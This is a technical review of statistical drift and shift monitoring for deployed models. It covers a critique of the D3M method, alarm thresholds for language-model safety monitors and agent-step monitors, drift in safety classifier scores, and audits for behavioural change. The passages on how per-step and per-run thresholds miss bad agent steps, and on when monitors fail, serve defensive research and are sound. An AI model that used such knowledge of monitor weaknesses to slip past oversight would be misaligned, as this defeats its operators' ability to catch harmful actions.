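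Suppose that d_p = 10, ξ = 0.3, ε_f = 0.05 and α = β = 0.05. Then r = 1, and with the unspecified constant set to one,

m = (2/0.2)² × (10 + 3.0) ≈ 1,300 cases.

If the true error rate rose from 5% to 35%, an exact test at the 5% level would detect the rise with 95% power from 16 labelled cases. The unlabelled test would need many more cases, about 10,300 with d_p = 100, because it has to allow for chance disagreement by every model in H_p.

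For the classifier with a 10% launch error, the theorem applies only if ξ exceeds 0.2. When the routine share falls from 80% to 40%, ξ is at most 0.30. At that value, with d_p = 10, the formula gives m = 5,200 cases. The proof contains a sharper version of the formula, which uses ε_q − ε_p in place of ξ − 2ε_f. If the models are flexible enough to reach the largest possible disagreement, ε_q − ε_p is 0.3 and m falls to about 580.

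The number of training cases is a more serious obstacle. The term exp(d − nε₀²) is small only when n is well above d/ε₀², and ε₀ can't exceed ε_f because training error can't be negative. With ε₀ = ε_f = 0.05 and the constant set to one, keeping this term to 1% takes

n = (d + ln 100)/0.05² = 400 × (d + 4.6).

For d = 10, this is about 5,800 training cases. A linear classifier on the 900 features in Nguyen and colleagues' hospital data has d = 901, so it would need about 360,000 patients, five times as many as they had for training. A neural network with a million weights typically has a VC dimension on the order of a million or more, and a dimension of a million would require about 400 million cases. These figures also hold only if every alternative model makes no training errors, since ε₀ = ε_f. Halving ε₀ quadruples the number of cases needed.

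Nguyen and colleagues also prove that if ξ > 0 but the maximum disagreement doesn't rise (ε_q ≤ ε_p), the power is only of order α, however many cases the monitor sees. Suppose H_p contains only f, the correct rule g and one other model, h. The classifier's error rises from 10% to 20%, so g disagrees with it on 10% of cases at launch and 20% in use. If h disagrees with it on 20% of cases at launch and 10% in use, the maximum disagreement is 20% both times, and the monitor raises an alarm in only about 5% of batches.

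A more accurate deployed model reduces this problem. Since ε_p is at most 2ε_f, the maximum disagreement must increase whenever the error rises above twice its launch rate, provided that the correct rule is in H.

### Three problems with the guarantees

Each of the following objections rests on a direct calculation from the definitions and proofs in the June 2025 version of Nguyen and colleagues' paper. None comes from the paper itself or another source.

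The definition of a non-deteriorating shift excludes many harmless shifts. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a new group makes up 20% of patients and the classifier's error rate falls from 10% to 9%. Suppose also that H contains a model that agrees with f on every familiar patient and disagrees with f on every new one. This model fits the training data as well as f does, but its disagreement with f rises from 0% to 20%. Then ξ is at least 0.2 and the shift counts as deteriorating, even though the classifier has become more accurate.

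The same can happen without new kinds of patients. Suppose a group that f always classifies correctly grows from 5% to 10% of cases, while another such group shrinks. The error rate of f stays at 10%. A second model that gets the growing group wrong but corrects half of f's errors also has a 10% error rate at launch. If the cases it corrects stay as common as before, its disagreement with f rises from 10% to 15%. The claimed limit on false alarms covers neither of these shifts.

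Lemma A.1 is supposed to connect disagreement with actual errors. It assumes that the total variation distance between the launch and deployment distributions is at most κ and that the alternative model has a launch error of at most ε. It then states that the two definitions of deterioration are equivalent if

Q(f ≠ h) − P(f ≠ h) ≥ 2(κ + ε).

But the left side is the change in the probability of a single event, so it can't exceed the total variation distance, which is at most κ. The condition would therefore require κ ≥ 2κ + 2ε, which is possible only if κ and ε are both zero, and κ = 0 means there is no shift.

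One direction of the lemma holds without this condition, because if the error rate rises, g itself disagrees with f more often, so ξ > 0. The other direction fails whatever constant is used. In the example of the new patient group, the disagreement gap and the total variation distance are both 0.2, so the gap is as large as it can be, but the error rate still falls.

Third, the false-positive bound in Corollary A.4 seems to fail when the monitor takes its threshold from an empirical quantile. Suppose a classifier f errs on one region of inputs that contains 10% of launch cases. Ten other models classify all launch cases correctly, so they all disagree with f on this region and nowhere else. In use, the inputs come from ten new regions, each with 10% of cases, and each alternative model disagrees with f on a different one. One of the ten models is the correct rule, so f's error rate is still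 10%. No model disagrees with f more often than before, so ξ = 0, and the corollary puts the false-positive rate at about 5% if the training sample is large.

During calibration, the maximum disagreement is the share of a batch that falls in a single region. In batches of 1,000, this share exceeds 11.6% less than 5% of the time. After the shift, the monitor takes the largest of ten shares. If these were independent and each had a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, the probability of an alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The shares are slightly dependent and the counts are whole numbers, but the probability for batches of 1,000 is still about 38%. More models that disagree with f in different places would raise it further.

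The proof assumes a lower bound on how far the quantile lies above ε_p, but the result it uses, Lemma A.7, gives only an upper bound of about the same size.

A higher threshold solves the problem. It has to include a uniform-convergence margin, which is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − α, no model in H_p exceeds its true disagreement rate by more than the margin. For the ten models and 1,000 cases, Hoeffding's inequality with a Bonferroni correction gives a margin of √(ln(10/0.05)/2,000), or 5.1 points, so the threshold becomes 15.1%. Exact binomial probabilities allow an alarm at 12.6%. For a general class, the margin is of order

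√((d_p + ln(1/α))/m).

The operator can use 2ε_f in place of the unknown ε_p. The sample size in the power theorem already allows for this margin. With 1,300 cases and d_p = 10, the margin is 0.1, so the threshold is 0.2, halfway between 2ε_f = 0.1 and ξ = 0.3. The repaired test therefore needs a sample of the same order, but it still protects against false alarms only when the maximum disagreement has not risen.

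### Power on three benchmarks

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts that Ginsberg and colleagues had used to test Detectron. In the first, a model trained on data from heart patients in Cleveland and Hungary received data from patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. In the second, a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs received CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection made in a similar way. In the third, which uses the Camelyon17 dataset, a model that detects cancer in tissue images received images from a different hospital. All three shifts harm performance. In Ginsberg and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell from 87% to 77% on the photographs and from 93% to 81% on the tissue images.

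The table gives the power for different numbers of new cases. D3M's results use a significance level of 10%, and the others use 5%. The last row for each dataset gives the best result at each number of cases among the other methods Ginsberg and colleagues tested.

| Dataset | Method | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| | Detectron, disagreement | 24% | 57% | 82% | – | – |
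| | Detectron, entropy | 45% | 88% | 100% | – | – |
| | Best other method | 15% | 51% | 98% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10.1 | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| | Detectron, disagreement | 37% | 54% | 83% | – | – |
| | Detectron, entropy | 35% | 56% | 92% | – | – |
| | Best other method | 33% | 52% | 74% | – | – |
| Camelyon17 | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| | Detectron, disagreement | 97% | 100% | 96% | – | – |
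| | Detectron, entropy | 97% | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| | Best other method | 42% | 62% | 89% | – | – |

D3M comes close to Detectron on the tissue images but is clearly weaker on the heart data with 20 or 50 cases. The published comparison makes D3M look better than it is. Nguyen and colleagues state a 10% level for all the experiments, but their figures for the other methods are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues measured at 5%. They also leave out Detectron's entropy version, which was the strongest method on most of these tests.

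The high power of these monitors doesn't show that they can distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. With correct labels for 50 of the CIFAR-10.1 photographs and a known error rate of 13% at launch, an exact test that counted errors would detect a rise to 23% only 49% of the time at the 5% level, and 62% of the time at the 10% level. Without labels, Detectron's entropy version reached 92% and D3M reached 74%. They can exceed the labelled test because they respond to changes in the inputs, which are easier to detect here than the rise in errors. A harmless shift that caused as much disagreement would trigger them just as readily, but none of these benchmarks includes such a shift.

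D3M's power also varied greatly between training runs. On the heart data, the standard deviation over ten runs was 28 percentage points with 20 cases, more than the average power of 25%. It was 33 points with 50 cases and still 10 points with 100. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the random sampling of scores causes much of this variation. The dataset has only 920 patients, which may also contribute.

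These averages leave out every run whose false-positive rate on unchanged data was 10% or higher. Nguyen and colleagues kept training with new random seeds until they had ten runs below this limit, and they don't report how many failed. The exclusion probably doesn't inflate the power, because the discarded monitors raised alarms more readily. But an operator who calibrates D3M once may get a monitor that would have failed this check. Nguyen and colleagues recommend measuring the false-positive rate on further held-out data before deployment, and calibrating again with more batches or different settings if the rate is too high.

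They also searched for D3M settings that combined a low false-positive rate with high power against the shift in question. An operator can check the false-positive rate in advance, but measuring power requires examples of the deterioration that the monitor is supposed to find. D3M is sensitive to these settings. If the temperature, which controls how varied the sampled labels are, is too high, the monitor can raise an alarm on every batch, including unchanged ones.

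### Hospital patients over time and by age

The best evidence that D3M can ignore a harmless shift comes from hospital records. Nguyen and colleagues used data on more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, taken from the GEMINI clinical dataset, to predict death within 14 days. They trained a model on patients admitted up to the first half of 2017 and validated it on the second half. They then monitored it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021, in batches of 200 patients.

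The model's performance hardly declined over these four years, although the share of patients who died varied between about 3.0% and 4.5%. D3M rarely raised an alarm at the 5% level. Several methods that measure the distance between distributions often raised alarms, so the patients' data had changed noticeably. This supports using D3M as a more selective alternative to a test for any change, but the evidence comes from only one model and one kind of harmless shift.

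In a second experiment, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and replaced between 0% and 100% of the test patients with people over 85. As the share of older patients grew, the model's performance fell and D3M raised alarms more often. Its power was similar to that of the strongest other methods.

The tolerance determines whether all of these alarms would be useful. The death rate was 0.8% among the younger patients and 7.8% among those over 85. A model that predicted survival for everyone would have an error rate of 2.2% if a fifth of the patients were over 85. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the shift would be harmful for that model only if more than about 71% of patients were over 85. Alarms at smaller shares also count as successes in the experiment, because D3M's definition of deterioration has no tolerance.

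## Setting alarm thresholds for language-model monitors

The monitors described so far assess a batch or a stream as a whole. Operators of language models also use monitors that assess one item at a time. For example, a safety classifier scores each prompt for how harmful it looks, and an agent monitor scores each step an AI agent takes as it uses software tools to complete a task. When a score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and the system blocks the output, stops the agent or refers the case to a human reviewer.

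Such a monitor has a false-positive rate per item, so some false alarms are normal. If an agent completes 1,000 safe runs a day and the monitor flags 1% of them, reviewers get about 10 false alarms a day. Detecting drift in the whole stream is a separate problem. As with the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts, a rise in flagged runs isn't enough to establish drift, because users may have brought new tasks that the monitor misjudges.

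### A threshold from clean examples

To choose a threshold, the operator scores clean examples, which people have judged safe and which were not used to train the monitor. Setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of these scores does not reliably keep the false-positive rate to 1%. With 1,000 clean examples, the monitor would raise an alarm for any score above the tenth highest, and the true false-positive rate would exceed 1% in about 46% of samples of that size.

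An order-statistic threshold allows for this sampling error. The operator sorts the clean scores from highest to lowest and sets the threshold at the r-th highest, so that only scores strictly above it raise an alarm. Let c be the score that a fraction α of all safe items exceed. The threshold is too low only if it falls below c, which happens when fewer than r of the clean examples score above c. Each of them does so with probability α, so

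P(false-positive rate > α) = P(Binomial(m, α) ≤ r − 1).

If scores can tie, this probability is an upper bound. The operator uses the largest r for which it is at most δ. For r = 1, the threshold fails only if no clean example scores above c, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. As in the calculation for rare failures, the smallest usable sample is therefore

m ≥ ln δ/ln(1 − α).

Guaranteeing a false-positive rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence requires 59 clean examples. A 1% limit requires 299, and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. With fewer examples, even the highest clean score might be too low a threshold, so no finite threshold has the guarantee.

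An operator with exactly 299 examples has to use the highest score as the threshold, which makes the monitor stricter than necessary and lowers its power. More examples allow a lower threshold. The table gives the threshold for a 1% limit at 95% confidence and its average false-positive rate over many samples.

| Clean examples | Threshold | Average false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | highest score | 0.33% |
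| 1,000 | 5th highest | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 84th highest | 0.84% |

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) applies this rule to language-model monitors and notes that statisticians had already developed it for other classifiers. The rule requires a fixed scoring function and clean examples that are independent, not merely exchangeable, and come from the same distribution as the safe items in use.

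### Tokens, steps and runs

A monitor may score every token of an answer, every step of an agent or only the completed run, and the same false-positive rate leads to a different chance of a false alarm per run in each case. Suppose a monitor has a 1% false-positive rate per step and a safe run has 50 steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the run is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. The chance can be as low as 1% if a false alarm at one step always comes with false alarms at all the others, and as high as 50% if no run ever has more than one. When the monitor scores tokens, even a 0.1% rate per token gives a 63% chance of a false alarm in a 1,000-token answer, again assuming independence.

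The operator could divide the 1% by 50 and set each step's rate at 0.02%. Guaranteeing that rate with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 independent clean steps. Steps from the same run resemble one another, so the 15,000 steps might have to come from 15,000 different runs.

Recording only the highest score in each clean run greatly reduces the data needed to set a threshold. A run triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so the operator can treat these maxima as the clean scores. Then 299 clean runs are enough to limit the false-positive rate to 1% per run, no matter how the steps within a run depend on one another. Deployment runs must still resemble the calibration runs, including in length. If steps are independent, a threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate for 50-step runs gives a rate of about 4% for 200-step runs.

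Limiting the false-alarm rate per run instead of per step makes a single bad step harder to detect. Suppose the scores of clean steps are independent and normally distributed, and a bad step scores four standard deviations higher on average. A threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate per step is 2.33 standard deviations above the clean mean and catches 95% of bad steps. A 1% rate per 50-step run requires a threshold of 3.54 standard deviations, which catches 68%. If a reviewer has to read the whole run after any alarm, it still seems right to set the limit per run, because the reviewer's workload depends on the number of flagged runs.

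### Locked thresholds on new data

Each monitor Gao tested was a probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, which are the internal numbers the model computes while processing text. The four tasks were recognizing high-stakes prompts, predicting whether a model would refuse a request, predicting whether an agent would follow malicious instructions in a tool's output, and predicting whether a browser agent would fail its task.

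For each task, Gao set order-statistic thresholds for false-positive rates of 5% and 10%, with 95% confidence, and fixed them before applying them to the test data. The target was to detect at least 80% of positive cases. For each of the main activation monitors, the table pairs the false-positive rate on test data with the share of positive cases detected, in that order.

| Task | Clean calibration cases | Area under the curve | Threshold for 5% | Threshold for 10% |
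|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes prompts | 69 | 0.94 | 1.0%, 50% | 2.0%, 65% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.93 | 1.8%, 72% | 8.7%, 78% |
| Malicious instructions | 100 | 0.80 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| Browser tasks | 23 | 0.87 | none | none |

None of them reached 80%. Combining the activations with a monitor that read the visible text raised detection of high-stakes prompts to 64% and 74%, still below 80%. A monitor can have a large area under the curve and still detect few positives, because the area is computed from every pair of a positive and a clean case, while the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate depends on the few clean cases with the highest scores. On the malicious-instruction task, another probe had an area of 0.92 across individual attempts but detected none of the 38 unsafe cases at its 5% threshold.

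The 10% threshold for malicious instructions failed in a different way. It was the fifth highest of 100 clean scores, which should have kept the false-positive rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. On new user tasks, the monitor flagged 14 of 75 clean cases (19%). If the calibration and test cases had been independent draws from one distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. Gao concludes that the distributions differed. Several cases also share a user task, so the 100 calibration cases may contain less information than 100 independent ones, which could also explain the excess.

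Grouping ten attempts at the same task into one case also affected these results, because an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false positive. This grouping suits a system that may retry a task, but most systems run each task once. When Gao recalibrated the text-only monitor for the first attempt alone, it detected 36% of unsafe cases at the 5% threshold, compared with 5% for ten attempts, though the 36% is based on only 14 unsafe cases.

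The overall false-alarm rate can also be low when the rate for some groups is high. At the 5% threshold, the text-only monitor flagged 2 of the 75 clean cases, or 2.7%. Both came from tasks in the messaging program Slack, where the false-alarm rate was 14.3%.

The browser tasks had only 23 clean cases, and even a 10% threshold needs 29, so Gao set no threshold and rightly didn't count the absence of false alarms as a success. The two agent experiments used one model and few cases, so they are weak evidence about activation monitors in general, but better evidence that a certified threshold can fail when the tasks change.

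### Drift in a safety classifier's scores

Operators can also watch the distribution of a safety classifier's scores for drift. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) compares ways to do this for four classifiers. Two are small networks with 86 million parameters, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two are language models, Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters and ShieldGemma with 9 billion. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrases of harmful requests or requests in mixed languages.

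The main detector used the KS statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200. To set its threshold, Leong ran it on 50 harmless streams, recorded the largest statistic in each, and used the 97th percentile of those 50 values. Alarms are therefore counted per stream of up to 500 prompts.

All 800 shifted streams triggered an alarm at some point. In 87% of them, the alarm came after the shift and a matched harmless stream triggered none. The average delay was 40 prompts with the shorter window and 46 with the longer one, but it ranged from 24 for DeBERTa on known jailbreak prompts to 94 for Llama Guard on mixed languages. False-alarm rates on harmless streams were 2.0% for Text-Moderation, 3.0% for Llama Guard, 8.0% for ShieldGemma and 9.5% for DeBERTa.

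These differences may be partly due to chance, because 50 streams are too few for a reliable threshold. The 97th percentile lies between the second and third highest of 50 values. Even if the streams were independent, the order-statistic rule would give an upper limit on the false-alarm rate of only between 9% and 12% at 95% confidence. The calibration streams also overlapped, and one of them contained the same prompts as the harmless test streams.

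Leong stresses that the experiment tests whether a change in scores is detected, not whether accuracy has fallen. The reference prompts were harmless and most shifted prompts were harmful, so a classifier that works well should give the shifted ones higher scores. An alarm in this experiment may therefore mean that the classifier is working.

Three other detectors had different strengths:

- A betting test on the average score detected all 120 shifts in a smaller comparison, with no false alarms in 40 harmless streams. Its average delay was 36 prompts, compared with 28 for the KS detector when both used the same 500 reference scores. Its guarantee assumes a known reference mean. In simulations, estimating the mean from 500 scores raised the false-alarm rate from at most 0.8% to between 1.0% and 4.5%.
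- An MMD test on the classifiers' internal representations of the prompts detected all 120 shifts as soon as it had a full window of 100 shifted prompts. Its false-alarm rate was 10% for Llama Guard and at most 3.3% for the others, based on 30 harmless windows each.
- A scan martingale, which runs 50 conformal test martingales with different starting points, raised false alarms on at most 1% of harmless streams for every classifier. It was less sensitive to gradual shifts. When shifted prompts grew to 30% of the stream, it detected 57% of shifts for Llama Guard and 77% for ShieldGemma, while the KS detector caught them all.

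Leong says that the scan martingale's anytime guarantee is not proved when all the p-values come from one fixed reference set. Ville's inequality needs each p-value to be valid given all the earlier ones. If the 500 reference scores happen to be unusually low, later harmless scores will keep looking too high, and a longer stream does not correct the error. The correction for multiple tests also covers only the 50 martingales active at once, while a long stream starts many more. The measured rate of 1% gives limited reassurance, because Leong drew the harmless streams from the same 500 reference scores.

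Real traffic is also more varied than a single set of prompts. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code and creative writing, the KS detector's false-alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on a sample of the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. Two runs of the same experiment gave CUSUM false-alarm rates of about 100% and 6.6%, and Leong makes no claim about how CUSUM handles such traffic.

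### Monitoring a system that keeps changing

Podkopaev and Ramdas's guarantee covers one fixed model, but operators often replace the model or add documents while a monitor is running. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) extends anytime-valid monitoring to a question-answering service that changes repeatedly. The service retrieves documents, scores each answer in a fixed list of candidates by how badly it fits, and returns every candidate that scores at or below a threshold. A miss occurs when the returned set omits the correct answer.

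After choosing each new configuration, the operator collects fresh labelled questions and sets the threshold at one of the highest scores of their correct answers. The order-statistic rule gives an upper bound, called the allowance, on the miss rate. With 100 questions and the threshold at the tenth highest score, the miss rate averages about 10%, but the allowance at 98.75% confidence is 17.5%. With 1,000 questions and the threshold at the 100th highest score, the allowance would be about 12%. The monitor tolerates any miss rate up to the allowance, so a small calibration sample makes it less sensitive.

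The monitor then runs the betting test described earlier, with misses as the losses and the current allowance as the limit. The gambler's wealth carries over when the configuration changes, and the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δₑ. Dubey and Huo prove that the lifetime false-alarm probability is at most δₑ + δ_cal, where δ_cal is the total error probability of all the allowances, including those for configurations that the operator calibrated but never used. As long as every allowance used so far is correct, no bet has a positive expected gain, so Ville's inequality limits the false-alarm probability to δₑ. The chance that any allowance is wrong adds at most δ_cal.

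The operator can change the system any number of times, but has to divide δ_cal among all the calibrations. If each of 100 independent calibrations had a 5% chance of giving a wrong allowance, the chance of at least one wrong allowance would be 99.4%. The operator must also fix the configuration, allowance and bet before each question arrives. Keeping the old model's threshold after switching to a new model breaks the guarantee. When Dubey and Huo replaced a language model with a smaller one, fresh calibration gave a miss rate of 8.9%, below the 10% target, while calibration on the old model's scores gave 15.4%.

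The main experiment replayed the stored scores of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on multiple-choice questions and switched to a single subject after 500 questions. The limit on false alarms was 5%. By question 5,000, the monitor had raised an alarm in all 210 runs whose shift a separate audit had rated harmful, and in none of the 222 runs with a benign shift or no shift. Because the shifts came early, these results don't show how quickly the monitor would react after a long period of good performance. The monitor also needs the correct answer to every question it bets on.

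Smaller rises are harder to detect. In simulations with an allowance of 10%, the monitor detected a rise in the miss rate to 12.3% in 60% of runs by question 5,000. CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts detected it in 92% to 94% of runs, but they used the true new rate and thresholds tuned for 5,000 questions. With the same thresholds, they raised false alarms in 19% to 27% of runs of 20,000 questions, compared with 3.6% for the monitor.

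### Auditing a model for changed behaviour

An outside auditor may have to check a model that its developer can change without notice. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequential test that needs only the model's outputs. The auditor sends the same prompts to an approved version and the current one, and a scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1 on a property such as toxicity. Because the auditor supplies the prompts, changes in what users ask can't trigger an alarm.

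The test bets with a small neural network φ, which learns from earlier scores to tell the two versions apart. For each prompt, let b be the approved version's score and b′ the current version's. The wealth is multiplied by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/exp(ε),

where ε is the tolerance and the values of φ stay between −½ and ½. The null hypothesis is that the average of φ(b) − φ(b′) is at most ε for every network in the chosen class. The expected factor is then at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1. An alarm at a wealth of 1/α therefore has a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most α.

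Richter and colleagues compared Llama 3 with copies whose safety training they had removed, using no tolerance and α = 5%. Even for the copies closest to the original, almost 80% of tests raised an alarm within 2,000 prompts. Tests on unchanged models raised false alarms less than 5% of the time.

The tolerance is harder to choose than one for an error rate because it is on the scale of the network's output. Richter and colleagues set it by measuring a change they considered acceptable, a difference in sampling settings for Llama 3. The distance was 0.0038, and a tolerance of this size divides the wealth by about 45 over 1,000 prompts. The test also responds to improvements. In a translation experiment, it raised an alarm in nearly all runs after 100 samples because the second model was much better. An auditor who cares only about harm would need a one-sided test of the average score. Richter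 and colleagues warn that their test is not designed to detect changes that appear only on rare prompts.

Later work makes tolerances easier to interpret and audits more flexible. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) defines a behavioural shift as a change in a chosen measure that exceeds a set threshold, such as 10 percentage points in the share of prompts that produce a behaviour. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets an auditor use earlier results to choose which group of cases to test next. It also combines e-processes with change detection to find failures that emerge during the audit.

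*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) argues that the judge need not be more capable than the model, because its biases cancel when its ratings from before and after a change are compared. This works only if the judge makes the same errors both times, and a judge that can't recognize a certain harm will still miss an increase in it. The paper also warns that a model may pass a safety test when it reasons before answering and fail when it answers directly. An auditor therefore has to use the same reasoning settings before and after the change, and test the settings that users get.

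## How the assumptions fail in use and how to check them

Most of the guarantees so far assume that cases are independent or exchangeable, and that neither the model nor the monitor affects the cases that follow. Deployed models often break these assumptions. The monitor then keeps running as usual, but its false-alarm rate is no longer the stated one.

### Dependent cases

Neighbouring cases often share a patient, a ward or a faulty scanner, so errors tend to come in clusters. This makes an average less reliable than the number of cases suggests. Suppose successive losses have correlation ρ, losses two cases apart have correlation ρ², and so on. If σ² is the variance of one loss, the variance of the average of n losses is approximately

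(σ²/n) × (1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + …) = (σ²/n) × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, this is three times the variance for independent cases. A test that ignores the correlation sets its threshold 1.645 estimated standard deviations above the limit, which is only 1.645/√3 = 0.95 true standard deviations. A normal variable exceeds its mean by that much about 17% of the time, so this is the false-positive rate of the nominal 5% test.

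| Correlation between successive cases | Variance compared with independent cases | False-positive rate of a nominal 5% test | Independent cases that 624 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 times | 7% | 510 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 times | 11% | 340 |
| 0.5 | 3 times | 17% | 210 |
| 0.8 | 9 times | 29% | 70 |

A weak correlation can increase the variance of the mean score as much as a strong one if many cases share it. If 1,000 scores come from 50 patients with 20 scores each, and any two scores from the same patient have a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9.

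Betting tests have the same weakness. The bet of λ = 0.392 against a 15% limit is fair only if every case has at most a 15% chance of an error, given all earlier cases. If the error rate averages 15% but errors on consecutive cases have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of an error is 57.5% after an error and 7.5% after a correct answer. By a standard approximation, the wealth then has about a one in three chance of ever reaching the alarm threshold of 20, instead of at most 5%. An operator who cares about the average error rate would call these alarms false, although they would be correct under the stricter null hypothesis that limits the chance of an error on every case.

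An operator can check for dependence between cases by dividing a quiet period into batches and comparing their error rates. If cases are independent and the error rate is 10%, the error rates of 100-case batches should have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 5.2 points, the variance is three times that expected under independence. Slow drift in the risk also increases the variance, so this check can't tell drift from clustering, but either is a reason to distrust the nominal false-alarm rate.

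One remedy for correlation between nearby cases is to treat the average of a block of cases as a single observation. With ρ = 0.5, neighbouring blocks of 20 cases have a correlation below 4%, and the test that needed 624 independent labels now needs about 1,900. An operator who can label only 20 of each day's 1,000 cases can simply choose them at random. The chosen cases are about 50 apart on average, so correlation between close neighbours hardly matters, although a fault that affects a whole day still matters.

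### A martingale on real forecasting streams

Conformal test martingales require exchangeable scores. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tested whether a working system's scores are exchangeable. They used three pretrained forecasting models on five data streams of between 12,922 and 52,117 time steps. Two streams came from electricity transformers, and the other three covered weather, electricity use and road traffic. The forecasting models stayed fixed, while a small adapter corrected their forecasts and was updated at every step.

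The monitor scored each step by the size of the forecast error relative to the error the adapter predicted. It calculated p-values from the last 250 scores and bet on them. When its wealth reached 20, it raised an alarm, made the adapter learn faster for a while, and reset its wealth to 1. If the scores were exchangeable, a textbook version of this monitor would have at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm, by Ville's inequality.

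Han and Qu ran three versions of the system on each stream, with each forecasting model and three random seeds, for 135 runs. All 135 runs raised alarms, while the bound would have allowed about 7 to do so on average. The median run raised its first alarm by step 460, and the number of alarms per run ranged from 18 to 1,340.

These streams were clean only in that Han and Qu had not added any faults to them. Weather and traffic change over the months, so many of the alarms may have correctly detected change. To test whether the software was at fault, they gave the same monitor artificial scores that were independent and identically distributed. It raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs in every condition, even at the longest stream length. They then ran the complete system on artificial data with a smooth pattern, independent noise and no drift, and all 60 runs raised alarms within the first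 67 steps.

They conclude that the monitor works on exchangeable scores, but that the system's scores aren't exchangeable even when the data do not drift. They did not isolate the cause. One likely contributor is that each forecast covers 96 steps and the system receives all 96 correct values at once, so successive sets of labels share 95 values. The adapter also changes its future errors by learning from past ones.

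A different detector would not have helped. When Han and Qu fed the recorded p-values to CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts e-detectors, both raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. At a threshold of 10,000, Shiryaev-Roberts raised a median of 320 alarms per run, whereas exchangeable scores would have produced between 1 and 5. A standard test for autocorrelation did not reliably warn of the problem. It found dependence in 119 of the 135 runs, but it can also report dependence in uncorrelated data whose variance changes. It found none for the full system on the weather stream, although the system raised at least 115 alarms per run there.

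The alarms did harm through the response they triggered. On the weather stream, forecast errors rose for a while and the monitor raised an alarm every 5 to 10 steps, so the adapter never settled. At the worst step, the squared error was 12 times that of the same adapter without a monitor. With the other two forecasting models, errors grew past the experiment's safety limit in all six runs. Han and Qu traced this failure to one part of the response, the reset of the adapter's estimate of its own uncertainty. When the labels arrived 96 steps late, no run failed in this way, but the system was still less accurate than without the monitor.

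The study covers one system in one configuration, and its 135 runs on five streams are much weaker evidence than 135 separate streams would be. The control without drift is still a serious warning for any monitor that reads a model's scores while also changing the model. Han and Qu recommend that anyone who claims an anytime-valid guarantee also report the number of alarms on clean data and test the deployed software on data that satisfy the assumptions. They also point out that none of the statistical methods limits the damage from a false alarm. An operator has to do that separately, for example by requiring a person to approve any reset.

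### When predictions change outcomes

If staff act on a model's warnings and prevent some of the predicted harm, the model's measured error rate can rise. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 hospital patients as likely to be readmitted within 30 days. Without extra care, half of the flagged patients and 10% of the others would return, so the model would be wrong about 100 + 80 = 180 patients, or 18%. Doctors then give 80% of the flagged patients a follow-up appointment that halves their risk. Only 30% of the flagged patients now return, so the measured error rate rises to 22%, although the model predicts readmission without extra care as well as before.

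Counting only untreated patients would seem to fix this, but it can cause an alarm when doctors change their behaviour. The count includes 40 flagged patients with 20 errors and 800 others with 80 errors, so the error rate is 11.9%. If the doctors later stop trusting the model and treat nobody, the rate returns to 18%, which could trigger a monitor with a 5-point tolerance.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, keep the restriction to untreated patients but compare only those with the same predicted risk. In the example, half of the untreated flagged patients return, however many of the others the doctors treat. Either of two conditions makes this comparison valid:

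- Under conditional exchangeability, the doctor's decision depends on the prediction and other recorded facts, but not on anything else related to the patient's risk.
- Under time-constant selection bias, doctors may also use unrecorded facts, such as how frail a patient looks. At each predicted risk, untreated patients can then differ from patients in general, but the difference must stay the same over time so that it cancels when the monitor compares later patients with earlier ones.

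If the model keeps learning, its developers also have to retrain it on different patients from those in the monitor.

Feng and colleagues tested a version of CUSUM based on this idea, with a target false-alarm probability of 10%. The false-alarm rate exceeded the target when the reference sample was small, but not when it was large. Detection took much longer when doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and the risk changed most for those patients, because few of them remained in the untreated sample. In another simulation, doctors began to rely more on an unrecorded fact just as the model deteriorated, and the monitor's power fell by 30%. This could happen in practice if doctors notice that the model has become unreliable before the monitor raises an alarm.

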